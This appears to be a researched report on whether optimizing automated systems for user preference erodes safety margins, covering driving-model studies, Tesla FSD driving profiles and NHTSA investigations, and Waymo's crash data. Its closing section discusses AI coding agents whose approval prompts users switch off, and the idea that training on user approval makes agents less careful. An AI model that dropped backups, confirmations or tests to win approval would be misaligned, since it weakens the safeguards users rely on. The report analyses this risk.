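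Developers can also build safety into the training data. Yang and colleagues describe a method called Safety DPO, which uses both rule-based safety scores and similarity to human driving. In the two-style example, replacing the raters' choices with safety labels that favored A in one pair out of six would cancel the raters' preference. But a rule that checks only whether a trip ended in a crash would score A and B the same in almost every pair, so the labels would need to use something that varies on ordinary trips, such as time headway.

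## What happened when driving models were trained on style preferences?

Researchers have tested parts of this argument on driving models, using simulators and recorded traffic. Some trained models to drive in a style a user might ask for, such as aggressively. Others used similar training methods but ranked behaviors by safety rules. Researchers call both preference optimization, but only the first kind of study can show whether training on users' preferences reduces safety margins.

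### Training on aggressive driving

The most direct example uses data from Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker. *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes TrajHF, a method for changing the style of a trained driving model. The model takes in camera images, laser scans and the car's recent motion, and plans the next four seconds as eight points along a path. It first learned from as many as 6 million samples of ordinary driving.

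Li and colleagues then needed examples of aggressive driving. Labeling scenes by hand was inefficient, so they searched records of human takeovers, which they sorted into six classes such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative". This helped them find situations where style matters, such as overtaking in the opposite lane. They ended up with 4,489 clips of aggressive human driving.

For each scene in these clips, the model produced eight plans. A plan earned more reward the closer it stayed to the aggressive driver's actual path, and training made plans that scored above the group's average more likely. A second term kept the model close to its original behavior. The reward did not account for collisions or the distance to other road users, so a plan that passed a cyclist 30 centimeters closer than the human did would lose as much reward as one that passed 30 centimeters farther away.

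Five professional annotators compared the original and fine-tuned models in 199 scenes, without knowing which model produced each plan. They judged the fine-tuned model's plan at least as good a match for the aggressive style in 75 percent of comparisons. Ordinary supervised training on the same clips reached 65 percent. Both figures include ties, so it's unclear how often the fine-tuned model was judged better. Li and colleagues had also chosen scenes in which the original model strayed furthest from the desired style. The annotators judged how well each plan fit a style, not which car they would rather ride in.

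Li and colleagues published no collision figure for the fine-tuned model. They measured the annotators' choices, how far the model's plans were from human paths, and how much the plans varied. Variety fell by 29 percent on the aggressive test scenes, which fits the theory that optimization concentrates a model on fewer behaviors. Their score of 99.3 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions comes from a separate test on NAVSIM, a public benchmark. For that test they left out Li Auto's pretraining data and described no aggressive fine-tuning, so the score can't show whether learning to drive aggressively made collisions more likely.

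The paper's examples suggest that safety was worth checking. In one scene, pedestrians or cyclists and a parked vehicle are ahead in the car's lane, and another vehicle is approaching in the opposite lane. The original model tended to plan to stay behind the pedestrians or cyclists, but the fine-tuned model planned to pass them through the opposite lane. In another scene, both models planned to pass a vulnerable road user, the fine-tuned one at a much higher speed. Both maneuvers may have been safe, but the published measurements are not enough to tell.

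### A safety threshold that depends on the instruction

*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reported more of the figures needed to judge safety. Thirty people drove twenty scenarios in CARLA, an open driving simulator, using a gaming wheel and pedals. The model learns a profile of each driver's habits and also responds to instructions such as "I'm late for work".

To teach it to follow instructions, Wang and colleagues used this reward:

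reward = w₁ × safety + w₂ × efficiency + w₃ × comfort

The safety term is 1 if the time to collision stays at or above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The efficiency term grows as the car approaches a preferred speed, and the comfort term is 1 if steering and acceleration stay within limits. The instruction can change the weights, the preferred speed and the thresholds. GPT-5 proposed values within preset bounds for each scenario and style, and experts reviewed them. An aggressive instruction lowers the time-to-collision threshold, so the car can earn the full safety reward while driving closer to a collision. Wang and colleagues describe this as "directly tuning the model's safety margins".

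They tested the model on Bench2Drive, a set of short CARLA routes with traffic that reacts to the car. A route counts as a success if the car arrives in time without a traffic violation, and Wang and colleagues ended each route at the first collision. They compared their model with SimLingo, the existing model they had built on, and with a version of their own model whose three weights stayed fixed:

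| Model and instruction | Efficiency score | Success rate | Mean speed | Mean headway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo, conservative | 238.8 | 65.6% | 7.2 m/s | 29.1 m |
| SimLingo, aggressive | 247.6 | 65.8% | 7.7 m/s | 26.0 m |
| Fixed weights, conservative | 246.8 | 71.1% | 7.8 m/s | 26.9 m |
| Fixed weights, aggressive | 253.1 | 71.0% | 7.9 m/s | 26.5 m |
| Drive My Way, conservative | 237.1 | 71.6% | 6.2 m/s | 30.1 m |
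| Drive My Way, neutral | 245.0 | 71.0% | 6.3 m/s | 27.6 m |
| Drive My Way, aggressive | 281.6 | 67.4% | 7.7 m/s | 26.4 m |

Switching from the conservative to the aggressive instruction raised Drive My Way's efficiency score by 18.77 percent, compared with 3.70 percent for SimLingo. It also cut the headway distance by 12 percent. Time headway fell more because the car was also driving faster. Dividing the mean distance by the mean speed gives a rough time headway of 4.9 seconds for the conservative style and 3.4 seconds for the aggressive one, a drop of 30 percent.

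The success rate fell by 4.2 percentage points, or about nine routes if the test used Bench2Drive's usual 220. A difference that small could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues don't report a separate collision rate, but a faster car is unlikely to run out of time more often, so the extra failures were probably collisions or traffic violations.

In the fixed-weight version, the time-to-collision and comfort thresholds still changed with the instruction, but headway and success rate hardly did. Loosening the thresholds therefore seems to have contributed little to the loss by itself. The larger change appeared when an aggressive instruction could also put more weight on efficiency. Under that instruction, the full model's efficiency was 11 percent higher than the fixed-weight version's, and its success rate was 3.6 points lower.

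Even so, the aggressive version succeeded slightly more often than SimLingo. A company that compared it only with the older model would correctly conclude that the car had become faster without becoming less safe. But the fixed-weight version shows that the same training could have produced a safer car.

Models that learn a driver's habits show a similar pattern. In Wang and colleagues' results for ten driver profiles, the four profiles with the highest average speeds also had the four lowest driving scores, which combine the share of the route completed with penalties for violations such as collisions. Human evaluators rated how closely the model's driving resembled each person's own, with averages from 7.0 to 8.7 out of 10. A model that closely imitates a fast driver thus seems to reproduce some of that driver's risk.

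A more detailed comparison tested four drivers in emergency-braking scenarios. Adding an aggressive instruction shortened each driver's headway by 8 to 14 percent. All four driving scores fell, three by 2 points or less and the other by 11. The size of these changes is uncertain because each scenario type had only three test routes.

Human ratings didn't reflect the lower success rate. Five evaluators watched short clips and scored each from 0 to 10 based on how well the car followed the instruction, ride quality and apparent safety. The aggressive and conservative clips both averaged 8.3. Three of the five evaluators scored the aggressive clips higher in every type of scenario. If a company turned these scores into preference pairs, aggressive driving would win 60 percent of them, the same share as the riskier style in the earlier two-style example. But part of each score was for following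 the instruction, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the evaluator wanted to be driven that way.

### One model, several styles

*StyleDrive* (Hao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) labeled nearly 30,000 scenes from recordings of real traffic in the United States and Singapore as aggressive, normal or conservative, using rules about speed and spacing together with an AI model that interprets video. The researchers then trained existing driving models to imitate the human drivers, with the style label as an extra input. This is imitation rather than preference optimization, but it shows how much a selectable driving profile could reduce safety.

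In the most useful test, one model drove in the same style in every scene. It scored 97.4 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions in the aggressive style, 97.7 in the normal style and 98.2 in the conservative style. The aggressive style therefore lost about 44 percent more points for collisions than the conservative style. Its time-to-collision score was also lower, at 92.0 compared with 95.0.

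As with Drive My Way, the choice of baseline matters. The original model, which had no style input, scored only 96.7 for avoiding collisions. Adding style information improved safety even when the model drove aggressively, though the improvement was smaller in that setting.

StyleDrive's scoring could also hide a shrinking margin. To pass the time-to-collision test, a conservative plan must stay at least 1.2 seconds from a predicted collision, a normal plan 1.0 seconds and an aggressive plan 0.8 seconds. Hao and colleagues justify this by noting that people tolerate different amounts of risk. But a passenger's preference for aggressive driving doesn't make a 0.9-second margin any safer. If a company used such a scale, its cars could shift from conservative to aggressive plans, lose a third of this margin and still get the same score. The collision score avoids this problem because it is defined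 the same way for every style.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz, 2025) lets users mix driving styles instead of choosing one. It keeps the rewards for aggressiveness, comfort, speed and efficiency separate during training, so users can change their relative weights afterward without retraining the model. Another reward covers basic driving, including penalties for collisions and leaving the lane, and users can't change its weight. Drive My Way lacks this protection because an instruction can change the weight on safety.

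The settings worked as intended. More weight on speed made the car drive faster, and more weight on aggressiveness made it accelerate harder. In one right turn, sideways acceleration peaked at 4.2 m/s² with the aggressive setting and 0.9 m/s² with the comfortable one.

Surmann and colleagues conclude that the car adapts to preferences while still avoiding collisions. They tested ten trained versions on seven routes with 540 combinations of weights, but published collision rates averaged over all combinations, which could hide a high collision rate among the most aggressive settings. The cars also completed only 57 percent of their routes on average, and the experiment ignored traffic lights, so even a breakdown by style might not apply to a competent automated car.

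### When safety rules choose the winner

In *DriveDPO*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that TrajHF doesn't explicitly consider safety. They also object to training a car only to resemble human drivers. In an emergency stop, for example, a plan that ends a meter beyond the human's stopping point may hit the car ahead, while one that ends a meter short is usually safe. Both errors count the same when plans are scored only by their distance from the human's path.

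They therefore score each plan on both its likeness to the human path and NAVSIM's rules, which combine five measures:

overall score = collision avoidance × staying on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

The first stage of training uses both kinds of score. In the second stage, the model learns from preference pairs. The winner is the plan with the best combined score among 1,024 that the model has sampled. The loser is the plan closest to the human path among those with a poor overall score under the rules. Each pair thus contrasts a good plan with one that looks human but breaks the rules badly. Shang and colleagues tested the parts separately:

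| Training | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Staying on the road | Time to collision | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human likeness only | 97.6 | 91.2 | 92.9 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| Rules only | 95.3 | 97.3 | 88.7 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| Both | 97.9 | 97.3 | 93.6 | 84.0 | 88.8 |
| Both, then preference pairs | 98.5 | 98.1 | 94.8 | 84.3 | 90.0 |

Adding the rules to the goal of human likeness mainly kept the car on the road and reduced collisions only slightly. Training on the preference pairs then cut the points lost to collisions from 2.1 to 1.5 without slowing the car down. Preference optimization can increase a safety margin when the pairs contain information about danger.

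The model trained only on the rules lost almost twice as many points to collisions as the one trained only on human likeness. Its overall score was still 4.7 points higher, so a developer who looked only at that score would have chosen it. Shang and colleagues describe its behavior as aggressive. NAVSIM's rules reward progress as well as safety, and without human examples to restrain it, the model made more progress but had less time to collision.

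Liu and colleagues, whose TakeAD method learns from takeovers by a rule-based program, also chose their preference pairs for safety. They collected data in types of scenario where their model drove badly and collisions were likely. At each takeover, the program drove for two seconds, long enough for the car to recover. The model first learned to imitate these recoveries and then trained on pairs that favored the program's actions. Yang and colleagues list its final results on Bench2Drive as a driving score of 71.39 and a success rate of 40.83 percent. Li and colleagues instead used takeovers to find examples of aggressive driving. What a model learns from takeovers depends heavily on who intervened and which cases the developers kept.

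*Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need preference pairs. It takes the quarter of candidate plans closest to the human path and sorts them into desirable, undesirable and intermediate ones, using a reward based mostly on NAVSIM's rules. Training makes the desirable plans more likely and the undesirable ones less likely. The overall NAVSIM score rose from 88.3 to 89.6.

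Chen and colleagues report separate safety scores only for the finished model, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from safety. A comparison with WoTE, an earlier model with an overall score of 88.3, is a reason not to assume that much of it did. The two models had the same time-to-collision score and nearly the same collision score (98.4 for the new model and 98.5 for WoTE). The new model scored higher overall mainly because it made more progress and stayed on the road more reliably.

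### How much do the experiments show?

Drive My Way and StyleDrive provide the best evidence that a style preference can reduce a safety margin. Each compares styles within one model, and the aggressive style did worse on safety in both. The losses were modest, though, and StyleDrive relied on imitation. TrajHF shows that training can make a model more aggressive, but Li and colleagues didn't measure the effect on collisions. Surmann and colleagues measured collisions, but not separately for each style.

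SimLingo is the clearest case of a driving style changing with no measured loss of safety. When instructed to drive aggressively, it drove faster and 11 percent closer to the vehicle ahead, but its success rate stayed the same. Its usual headway may have been larger than necessary, or too few routes may have required the extra distance for its loss to affect the success rate.

None of these studies trained a model on riders' free choices between two ordinary trips. In the style experiments, the developers or the user explicitly asked for aggressive driving, so the tradeoff wasn't hidden. The results show that a model can give up safety for speed when it is rewarded for doing so. They don't show that ordinary ratings would create such a reward, and most of the simulator studies of passengers suggest that many riders would ask for more caution.

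The tests also have limits. Li and colleagues evaluated their fine-tuned model in an open-loop test, which scores a plan without driving it. Yang and colleagues warn that such tests can't show how small errors build up, how other road users react or whether the car can recover from a mistake. They include the original version of NAVSIM in this category. It simulates the car's motion, but the model plans only once and the surrounding traffic follows its recorded path. If an aggressive lane change would make the driver behind brake hard, the results don't include that reaction.

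A good NAVSIM score also doesn't guarantee good driving in a simulator that responds to the car. Shang and colleagues' model scored 90.0 on NAVSIM but succeeded on only 31 percent of Bench2Drive routes. In the results Yang and colleagues collected, the model EvaDrive scored 94.9 on NAVSIM and succeeded on 40 percent of Bench2Drive routes, while AutoVLA scored 89.1 and succeeded on 58 percent.

Bench2Drive is more realistic in this respect, because the car's decisions affect what happens next. It also concentrates on difficult situations, which makes large losses of safety easier to find. But even the best version of Drive My Way failed on 28 percent of its routes. A change from one crash per million trips to two would almost certainly go undetected in 220 simulated trips, whereas a shorter headway would show up on every route with a vehicle ahead.

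## Have cars on the road become riskier to please their users?

Tesla's and Waymo's cars have driven far more miles on public roads than any simulator study could cover, so their records might show increases in risk that a few hundred test routes can't. Both companies have openly made their cars drive more boldly, partly, it seems, because users wanted it. But no public evidence shows that this has caused more accidents. Waymo's published crash figures make a large increase unlikely, while Tesla hasn't released the figures needed to check.

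### Rolling through stop signs

Tesla's Full Self-Driving system (FSD) steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the driver must supervise it constantly and remains responsible for the car. In October 2020, a software update let some cars with FSD roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a car could do this only if the driver had enabled the feature in the profile settings; the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby; visibility was sufficient; and every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

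Fifteen months later, Tesla met twice with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States. The company then recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the feature with another update. Tesla knew of no crashes related to the feature, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said "there were no safety issues", according to Insurance Journal (2022).

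The recall report shows that the cars' behavior changed, and user preference clearly played a role, since the cars made rolling stops only for drivers who had turned the feature on. By January 2022, the feature was part of a driving profile called "Assertive". Fox Business' *Tesla recalling 54,000 Full Self-Driving vehicles that may run stop signs* quotes the message that introduced the profile, in which the car would keep "a smaller follow distance" and "may perform rolling stops".

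It is unknown whether accident risk rose. A car moving at 5.6 mph that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² stops within 1.7 meters, so rolling through a stop adds little risk if the sensors have detected everyone nearby. A full stop mainly protects people the sensors have missed, because it gives the car and its driver time to look again. In Rasmussen's terms, the feature removed one of several defenses.

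A second recall, in February 2023, covered all 362,758 cars with the test version of FSD. Fortune (2023) reports that the cars could drive straight from a turn-only lane, fail to stop completely or break speed limits. This recall is weaker evidence about preference, because few drivers would ask a car to go straight from a turn-only lane, and the recall still included incomplete stops a year after Tesla had disabled the deliberate ones.

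### Mad Max and the missing speed setting

Tesla released version 14 of FSD in October 2025. Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14 release notes* (2025) quotes Tesla as saying it added a new driving profile, Sloth, "to further customize driving style preference". Sloth was the most cautious profile. About a week later, Tesla added Mad Max. Electrek quotes Tesla as saying that Mad Max has "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than HURRY", which had been the fastest profile.

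Tesla's head of AI said Mad Max mode was for people running late for a flight or to pick up a child from school, according to *Tesla Mad max mode* on the fan site Tesla Magz. Tesla also reposted a user's praise that the car weaves "through traffic at an incredible pace, all while still being super smooth", which Shepardson quotes in *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode*. A smooth ride removes some of the discomfort that might otherwise make a rider ask the car to slow down.

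Reports disagree about how cars drive in Tesla's Mad Max mode. Zipper writes in *How Tesla’s ‘Mad Max mode’ raises concerns for self-driving car safety* that they roll through stop signs, while Tesla Magz reports that they stop fully. Zipper also describes a driver's video of a car in this mode reaching 82 mph near a 65 mph sign.

Drivers who select a profile called Mad Max can expect the car to drive aggressively, so the trade-off is visible to them, but not to people in the next lane. A less conspicuous change in the same generation of software affected everyone who used it. Magid explains in *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed* that drivers could previously set a maximum speed with a scroll wheel on the steering wheel. The wheel now selects one of five profiles (Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max), and only Sloth stayed within the speed limit.

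When Magid tried the Standard profile, it drove 5 to 10 mph over the limit. As an experiment, Magid let it pass a school when no children were around. The car went by at 30 mph, although its screen showed a limit of 20.

At 20 mph, a car with a half-second reaction time that brakes at 7 m/s² stops in about 10 meters. At 30 mph, it takes almost 20 meters, and it is still going about 26 mph at the point where the slower car would have stopped. A driver who picks a setting called Standard hasn't obviously agreed to that added risk, so Standard is a better candidate for quiet erosion of safety margins than Mad Max.

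However, user preference doesn't seem to explain why Tesla removed the speed setting. Magid quotes a Tesla engineer who wrote that maximum speed was "still too complicated, so we deleted it altogether". Magid wanted the setting back in order to drive more slowly.

The profiles also make it harder to tell what drivers want. According to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.4.5*, Sloth has lower speeds and more conservative lane choices than Chill. A driver who wants to obey the speed limit but finds Sloth's lane choices too timid has to pick a faster profile. If Tesla inferred preferences from how often people used each profile, it would mistake that driver for someone who wants to speed.

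Mad Max comes closer to showing that preference caused the change, because Tesla described it as a response to what hurried drivers want. But the drivers Tesla hears from may be unusual. Edward Niedermeyer, who has written a book about the company, told Zipper that Tesla has an incentive to release cheap, quirky updates that excite its online fans. Pleasing the most vocal customers is still optimizing for preference, even if most owners want something else.

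Tesla also bears less of the risk than a taxi company would. According to the release notes, the driver is responsible for the car's speed at all times, even though the driver can no longer set it directly. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who studies automated driving, told Zipper that the company decides to break the law while the driver suffers the consequences. A Florida jury rejected a similar defense in a case about Autopilot, Tesla's less advanced system, and awarded $243 million to the family of a person killed in a crash. Tesla is appealing.

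Research on speed gives some reason to expect more severe crashes. When Magid tried Hurry on an open freeway, the car drove at 75 mph in a 65 mph zone. By Nilsson's fourth-power rule, that increase would raise fatal crashes by about 77 percent. But the rule applies to whole streams of traffic, and some of Tesla's customers would drive at 75 mph anyway. The figure therefore doesn't estimate Hurry's actual effect, though it is a reason to collect data by profile.

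### What the Tesla investigations have found

On October 7, 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars and lists 58 reports, which include 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most of the reports are complaints to the agency, and the rest are media reports and crash reports that manufacturers must file.

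The two most common reports are of cars running red lights and entering lanes meant for oncoming traffic. In six crash reports, a Tesla ran a red light at an intersection and hit other vehicles, and four of those crashes injured someone. The agency concluded that FSD had "induced vehicle behavior that violated traffic safety laws". It hasn't established how often this happens or whether it amounts to a safety defect.

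Little evidence connects these violations to user preference. Some cars stopped completely at the red light before driving on, and several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. Software tuned to save time would presumably cause trouble at many intersections, so the cluster suggests the cars were misreading something about that one. The dates also rule out Mad Max as a cause, because it arrived after NHTSA opened the investigation, which was on the day Electrek published the version 14 release notes. Older profiles such as Hurry could have contributed, but the agency's summary doesn't mention profiles.

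When reporters asked about Mad Max later that month, NHTSA said it was in contact with Tesla to gather information. Zipper calls this a safety investigation, which goes further than the statement Shepardson quotes.

By December, complaints had grown to 62, and NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions. In January, Tesla asked for more time because it still had 8,313 records to review and could process about 300 a day (Carrier Management, 2026). NHTSA later gave the company until April 17 to answer the question about individual crashes (NHTSA, 2026). The investigation was still in its first stage, a preliminary evaluation, and no finding seems to have followed. In March 2026, NHTSA moved a different FSD investigation, which concerns nine crashes in poor visibility, to the next stage.

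Crash reports need similar care, because a system that was on during a crash didn't necessarily cause it. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes federal records of crashes in which Autopilot or FSD was reportedly on. In another case, a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Federal investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

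In the newest complaint, from September 2026, someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate about 1,000 robotaxis in Tesla's own service for speeding in school zones, citing three videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records no crashes, and the agency opened the file only to decide whether to grant the petition. The allegation resembles what Magid saw a year earlier. Even if the allegation is true, the cause could be a faulty map, a missed sign or a deliberate choice about speed.

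Tesla's own safety claims don't show whether cars crash more with FSD's faster profiles than with its slower ones. In a June letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and argued that Tesla had promoted FSD with misleading and incomplete statistics. Even a fair comparison between FSD and human drivers wouldn't show how the profiles differ from one another.

### Who wanted a bolder Waymo?

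In June 2025, Waymo's director of product management, David Margines, confirmed that the company was making its cars drive more like people. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) reports that engineers wanted to make rides less frustrating and a bit quicker. Margines also said the new behavior had made the cars safer, because other drivers can predict an assertive car more easily. SFist hadn't seen the data behind this claim.

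By the end of the year, people in San Francisco were noticing the change. Bindley describes two Waymos weaving between lanes in a tunnel and another changing lanes without signaling. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after watching it make an illegal U-turn. A pedestrian said a car began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front end.

These accounts differ in reliability. Two police officers saw the U-turn, but the report of a rolling stop came from a resident who had heard about it from a friend, and Waymo says its cars are designed to stop fully. The illegal U-turn could also have been a failure to read a sign. In the WUKY interview *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*, Bindley said that Waymo denied intending to bend the rules. But its cars now deliberately cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, as many human drivers would.

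Waymo has confirmed that its cars' behavior changed, but it hasn't published the headways or times to collision that would show by how much. Some of the change may not have reduced safety margins. A car that waits for an empty lane before passing a parked truck may be as safe as one that sits behind the truck.

At least one rider liked the result. Jennifer Jeffries, who has spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos, used to avoid taking them downtown because they got stuck, once for several minutes behind a double-parked car. She now takes them there without hesitation, but sometimes thinks "Ooh that was really close" during a ride. A company that counts trips would record her return to downtown rides but not those moments. Most simulator studies found that passengers prefer cautious driving, but their participants never got stuck downtown as Jeffries did.

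Drivers and pedestrians around the cars have preferences too. One San Francisco resident told Bindley that she doesn't want to be stuck behind a Waymo making a full stop on an empty street, but doesn't entirely trust the cars to judge when rolling through is safe. The pedestrian at the crosswalk preferred the older, more law-abiding cars. Waymo's stated concern about disrupting traffic reflects the preferences of drivers behind its cars as much as those of its passengers.

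Waymo itself stood to gain from expanding in San Francisco and fitting in more trips. Zipper argues that it also has an incentive to match the expectations of passengers who break traffic laws when they drive themselves. Because these motives would all have encouraged the same change, the public record can't show how much of it was due to rider preference. Data on riders' chosen settings can't show this either, because Waymo offers only one driving style.

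### Did Waymo's crash rate change?

Waymo's cars have a much better safety record than human drivers. Waymo reports that they drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. It estimates that human drivers have 3.77, so its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes. They also had 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, and 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

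Waymo's crash counts come from reports it must file with NHTSA, while the human crash rate comes from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas. Waymo adjusts the human rate to reflect where in each city its cars drive most, and raises it because about 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74 percent lower.

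Waymo researchers developed much of the method, including in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025), but they use public crash reports, so outsiders can check the results. Waymo acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists and that underreporting may vary between cities.

The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* also reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, considers Waymo's mileage tiny next to the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drove in 2023. But the reliability of a crash rate depends on how many crashes it includes, not on Waymo's share of national driving. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had more than 1,000 injury crashes over their mileage. They had about 180, and the difference is too large to be chance.

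Another objection is that Waymos sometimes drive empty, with nobody inside to be hurt. Waymo replies that this is unlikely to explain the whole reduction in injuries, since an empty car can still injure people outside it. The large reduction in pedestrian injuries supports this.

Whether Waymo's own safety margin shrank is a separate question, which requires comparing its later record with its earlier one. An earlier version of the same page, in which Waymo gives totals through December 2025, makes a rough comparison possible. The table subtracts those totals from the June 2026 ones and leaves out Atlanta, which the earlier totals didn't include:

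| | Through December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 170.7 million | 92.0 million |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.71 | about 0.58 |
| Crashes with an airbag deployment per million miles | 0.28 | about 0.33 |

Injury crashes became less common and crashes that set off an airbag became more common, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Waymo recorded no additional crashes with serious injuries, but it identifies these from police reports, which can arrive late. Crashes that injured pedestrians or cyclists didn't become more frequent. Waymo counted 12 through 2025 and 4 more by June 2026.

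In San Francisco, where residents had noticed the bolder driving, Waymo's injury rate fell from 0.77 per million miles through 2025 to roughly 0.48 in the first half of 2026. But the human crash rate Waymo uses for comparison there also fell, which suggests that its cars had expanded onto easier roads. Waymo's overall reduction relative to human drivers in the city barely changed, from 89.7 to 90.1 percent.

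The data also allow a rough check of the idea that assertive cars are safer. If passive driving was leading other drivers to run into Waymos, front-to-rear crashes should have become less common. The rate of such crashes that injured someone barely changed, from 0.33 per million miles through 2025 to about 0.31 afterward.

This evidence cannot cleanly isolate the effect of the new driving style. Waymo had confirmed the style by June 2025, so the first column includes at least half a year of it. The company was also improving its software in other ways, and bolder driving could have offset the resulting safety gain without raising the crash rate.

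Minor collisions might have shown a change sooner because they are more common. But on June 16, 2025, about two weeks after SFist's article, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some crashes with little damage. According to Waymo (2025), counts that include such crashes aren't comparable before and after that date. The rule change doesn't affect the figures for injuries and airbags.

### The school buses

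Waymo's most serious documented traffic violations involve school buses, which drivers must stop for while children get on and off. NHTSA began investigating in October 2025, after a Waymo in Georgia failed to stop properly for a bus. Texas officials said Waymos had illegally passed buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year (Khanna, 2025, *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says*). In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to correct the software.

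Waymo attributes the school bus incidents partly to a software issue, and no investigator has linked them to the change to a more assertive style. A link may seem plausible because the cars would slow or stop for a bus and then keep going. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo updated its cars on November 17 and believed they now handled buses better than human drivers. The Austin school district nevertheless reported five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had made fixes.

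The incidents continued in January. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes one in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote employee in Michigan to check whether the bus's signals were on. The employee wrongly answered "No", and the Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

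The car was the first vehicle to stop and had no passenger, so user preference is an unlikely explanation for that incident. The NTSB hasn't yet determined a probable cause for it or the others.

### What data would settle it

For Tesla, the missing evidence is the number of crashes and miles for each driving profile, software version and type of road. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks for some of this data. Tesla has to report monthly mileage with FSD on and off, and the software version in each incident. It must also explain why it made each relevant software change and how it thinks the change affects safety. Those answers could help show whether Tesla made the cars drive more aggressively to please drivers, and whether it knew of any added risk.

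But the details NHTSA requested for each incident don't include the driving profile, though the vehicle logs it also requested might contain it. Without the profile, even complete answers couldn't show whether cars crash more often in Mad Max than in Chill.

Simply comparing the two would also be misleading, because people who choose Mad Max may be in a hurry, take different roads or watch the car less carefully. It would be better to compare the same drivers on the same roads under different profiles. The removal of the speed setting is another useful test, because it changed how the car drove for people who hadn't asked for a faster one.

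Waymo could answer more of this question by publishing data it probably already has. It could give the dates of the software releases that made its cars more assertive, along with headways and times to collision on the same streets before and after each release. It could also publish the analysis behind Margines's claim that the new style is safer, and say what riders had asked for.

Crash counts alone would take much longer to reveal a small change. At 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo would need about 35 million miles before a change and 35 million after it to have a good chance of detecting a doubling in the crash rate. Detecting a 20 percent increase would take roughly 600 million miles before and 600 million after. Waymo currently drives about 100 million miles every six months, so the miles after the change would take about three years to accumulate, and Waymo would have updated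 the software many times by then.

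## Do software agents drift toward risks that users reward?

Users often turn off software agents' safeguards, and do so more as they gain experience. The companies that run the agents can count how often this happens, whereas the crash records of automated cars can't show how much riders' tastes have changed the driving. It is less certain that training on user approval makes the agents themselves less careful. Experiments show that it can, but no public investigation seems to have traced a serious accident with an agent to such training.

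### What an agent holds in reserve

An agent's safety margin consists of the safeguards that keep a mistake from causing lasting harm. Suppose a developer asks an agent to free up space on a company server. A careful agent has permission to change only one folder. It makes a backup, asks the developer to confirm before it deletes anything permanently, and runs the software's tests before reporting that the task is done.

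The developer feels all of this as delay. The backup takes four minutes and the tests take six. The request for confirmation arrives during lunch, so the agent sits idle for an hour. Then most of the old files turn out to be in a second folder, and the agent has to ask for access to that one too. Almost every time, nobody needs the backup, the tests pass and the developer says yes.

Dangerous requests may be too rare to keep developers alert. If a developer answers 100 requests each workday and one in 20,000 is dangerous, the developer will see a dangerous one about once every ten months. By then the developer has approved thousands of harmless requests and has little reason to read the next one closely.

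### Turning off the questions

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users who tire of the prompts can run the agent in a sealed-off environment, which is safe but takes work to maintain. Switching the prompts off is easier but unsafe in most situations.

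Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The share rose gradually to more than 40 percent by 750 sessions. The Bay Area commuters also moved gradually to shorter headways over their first few drives.

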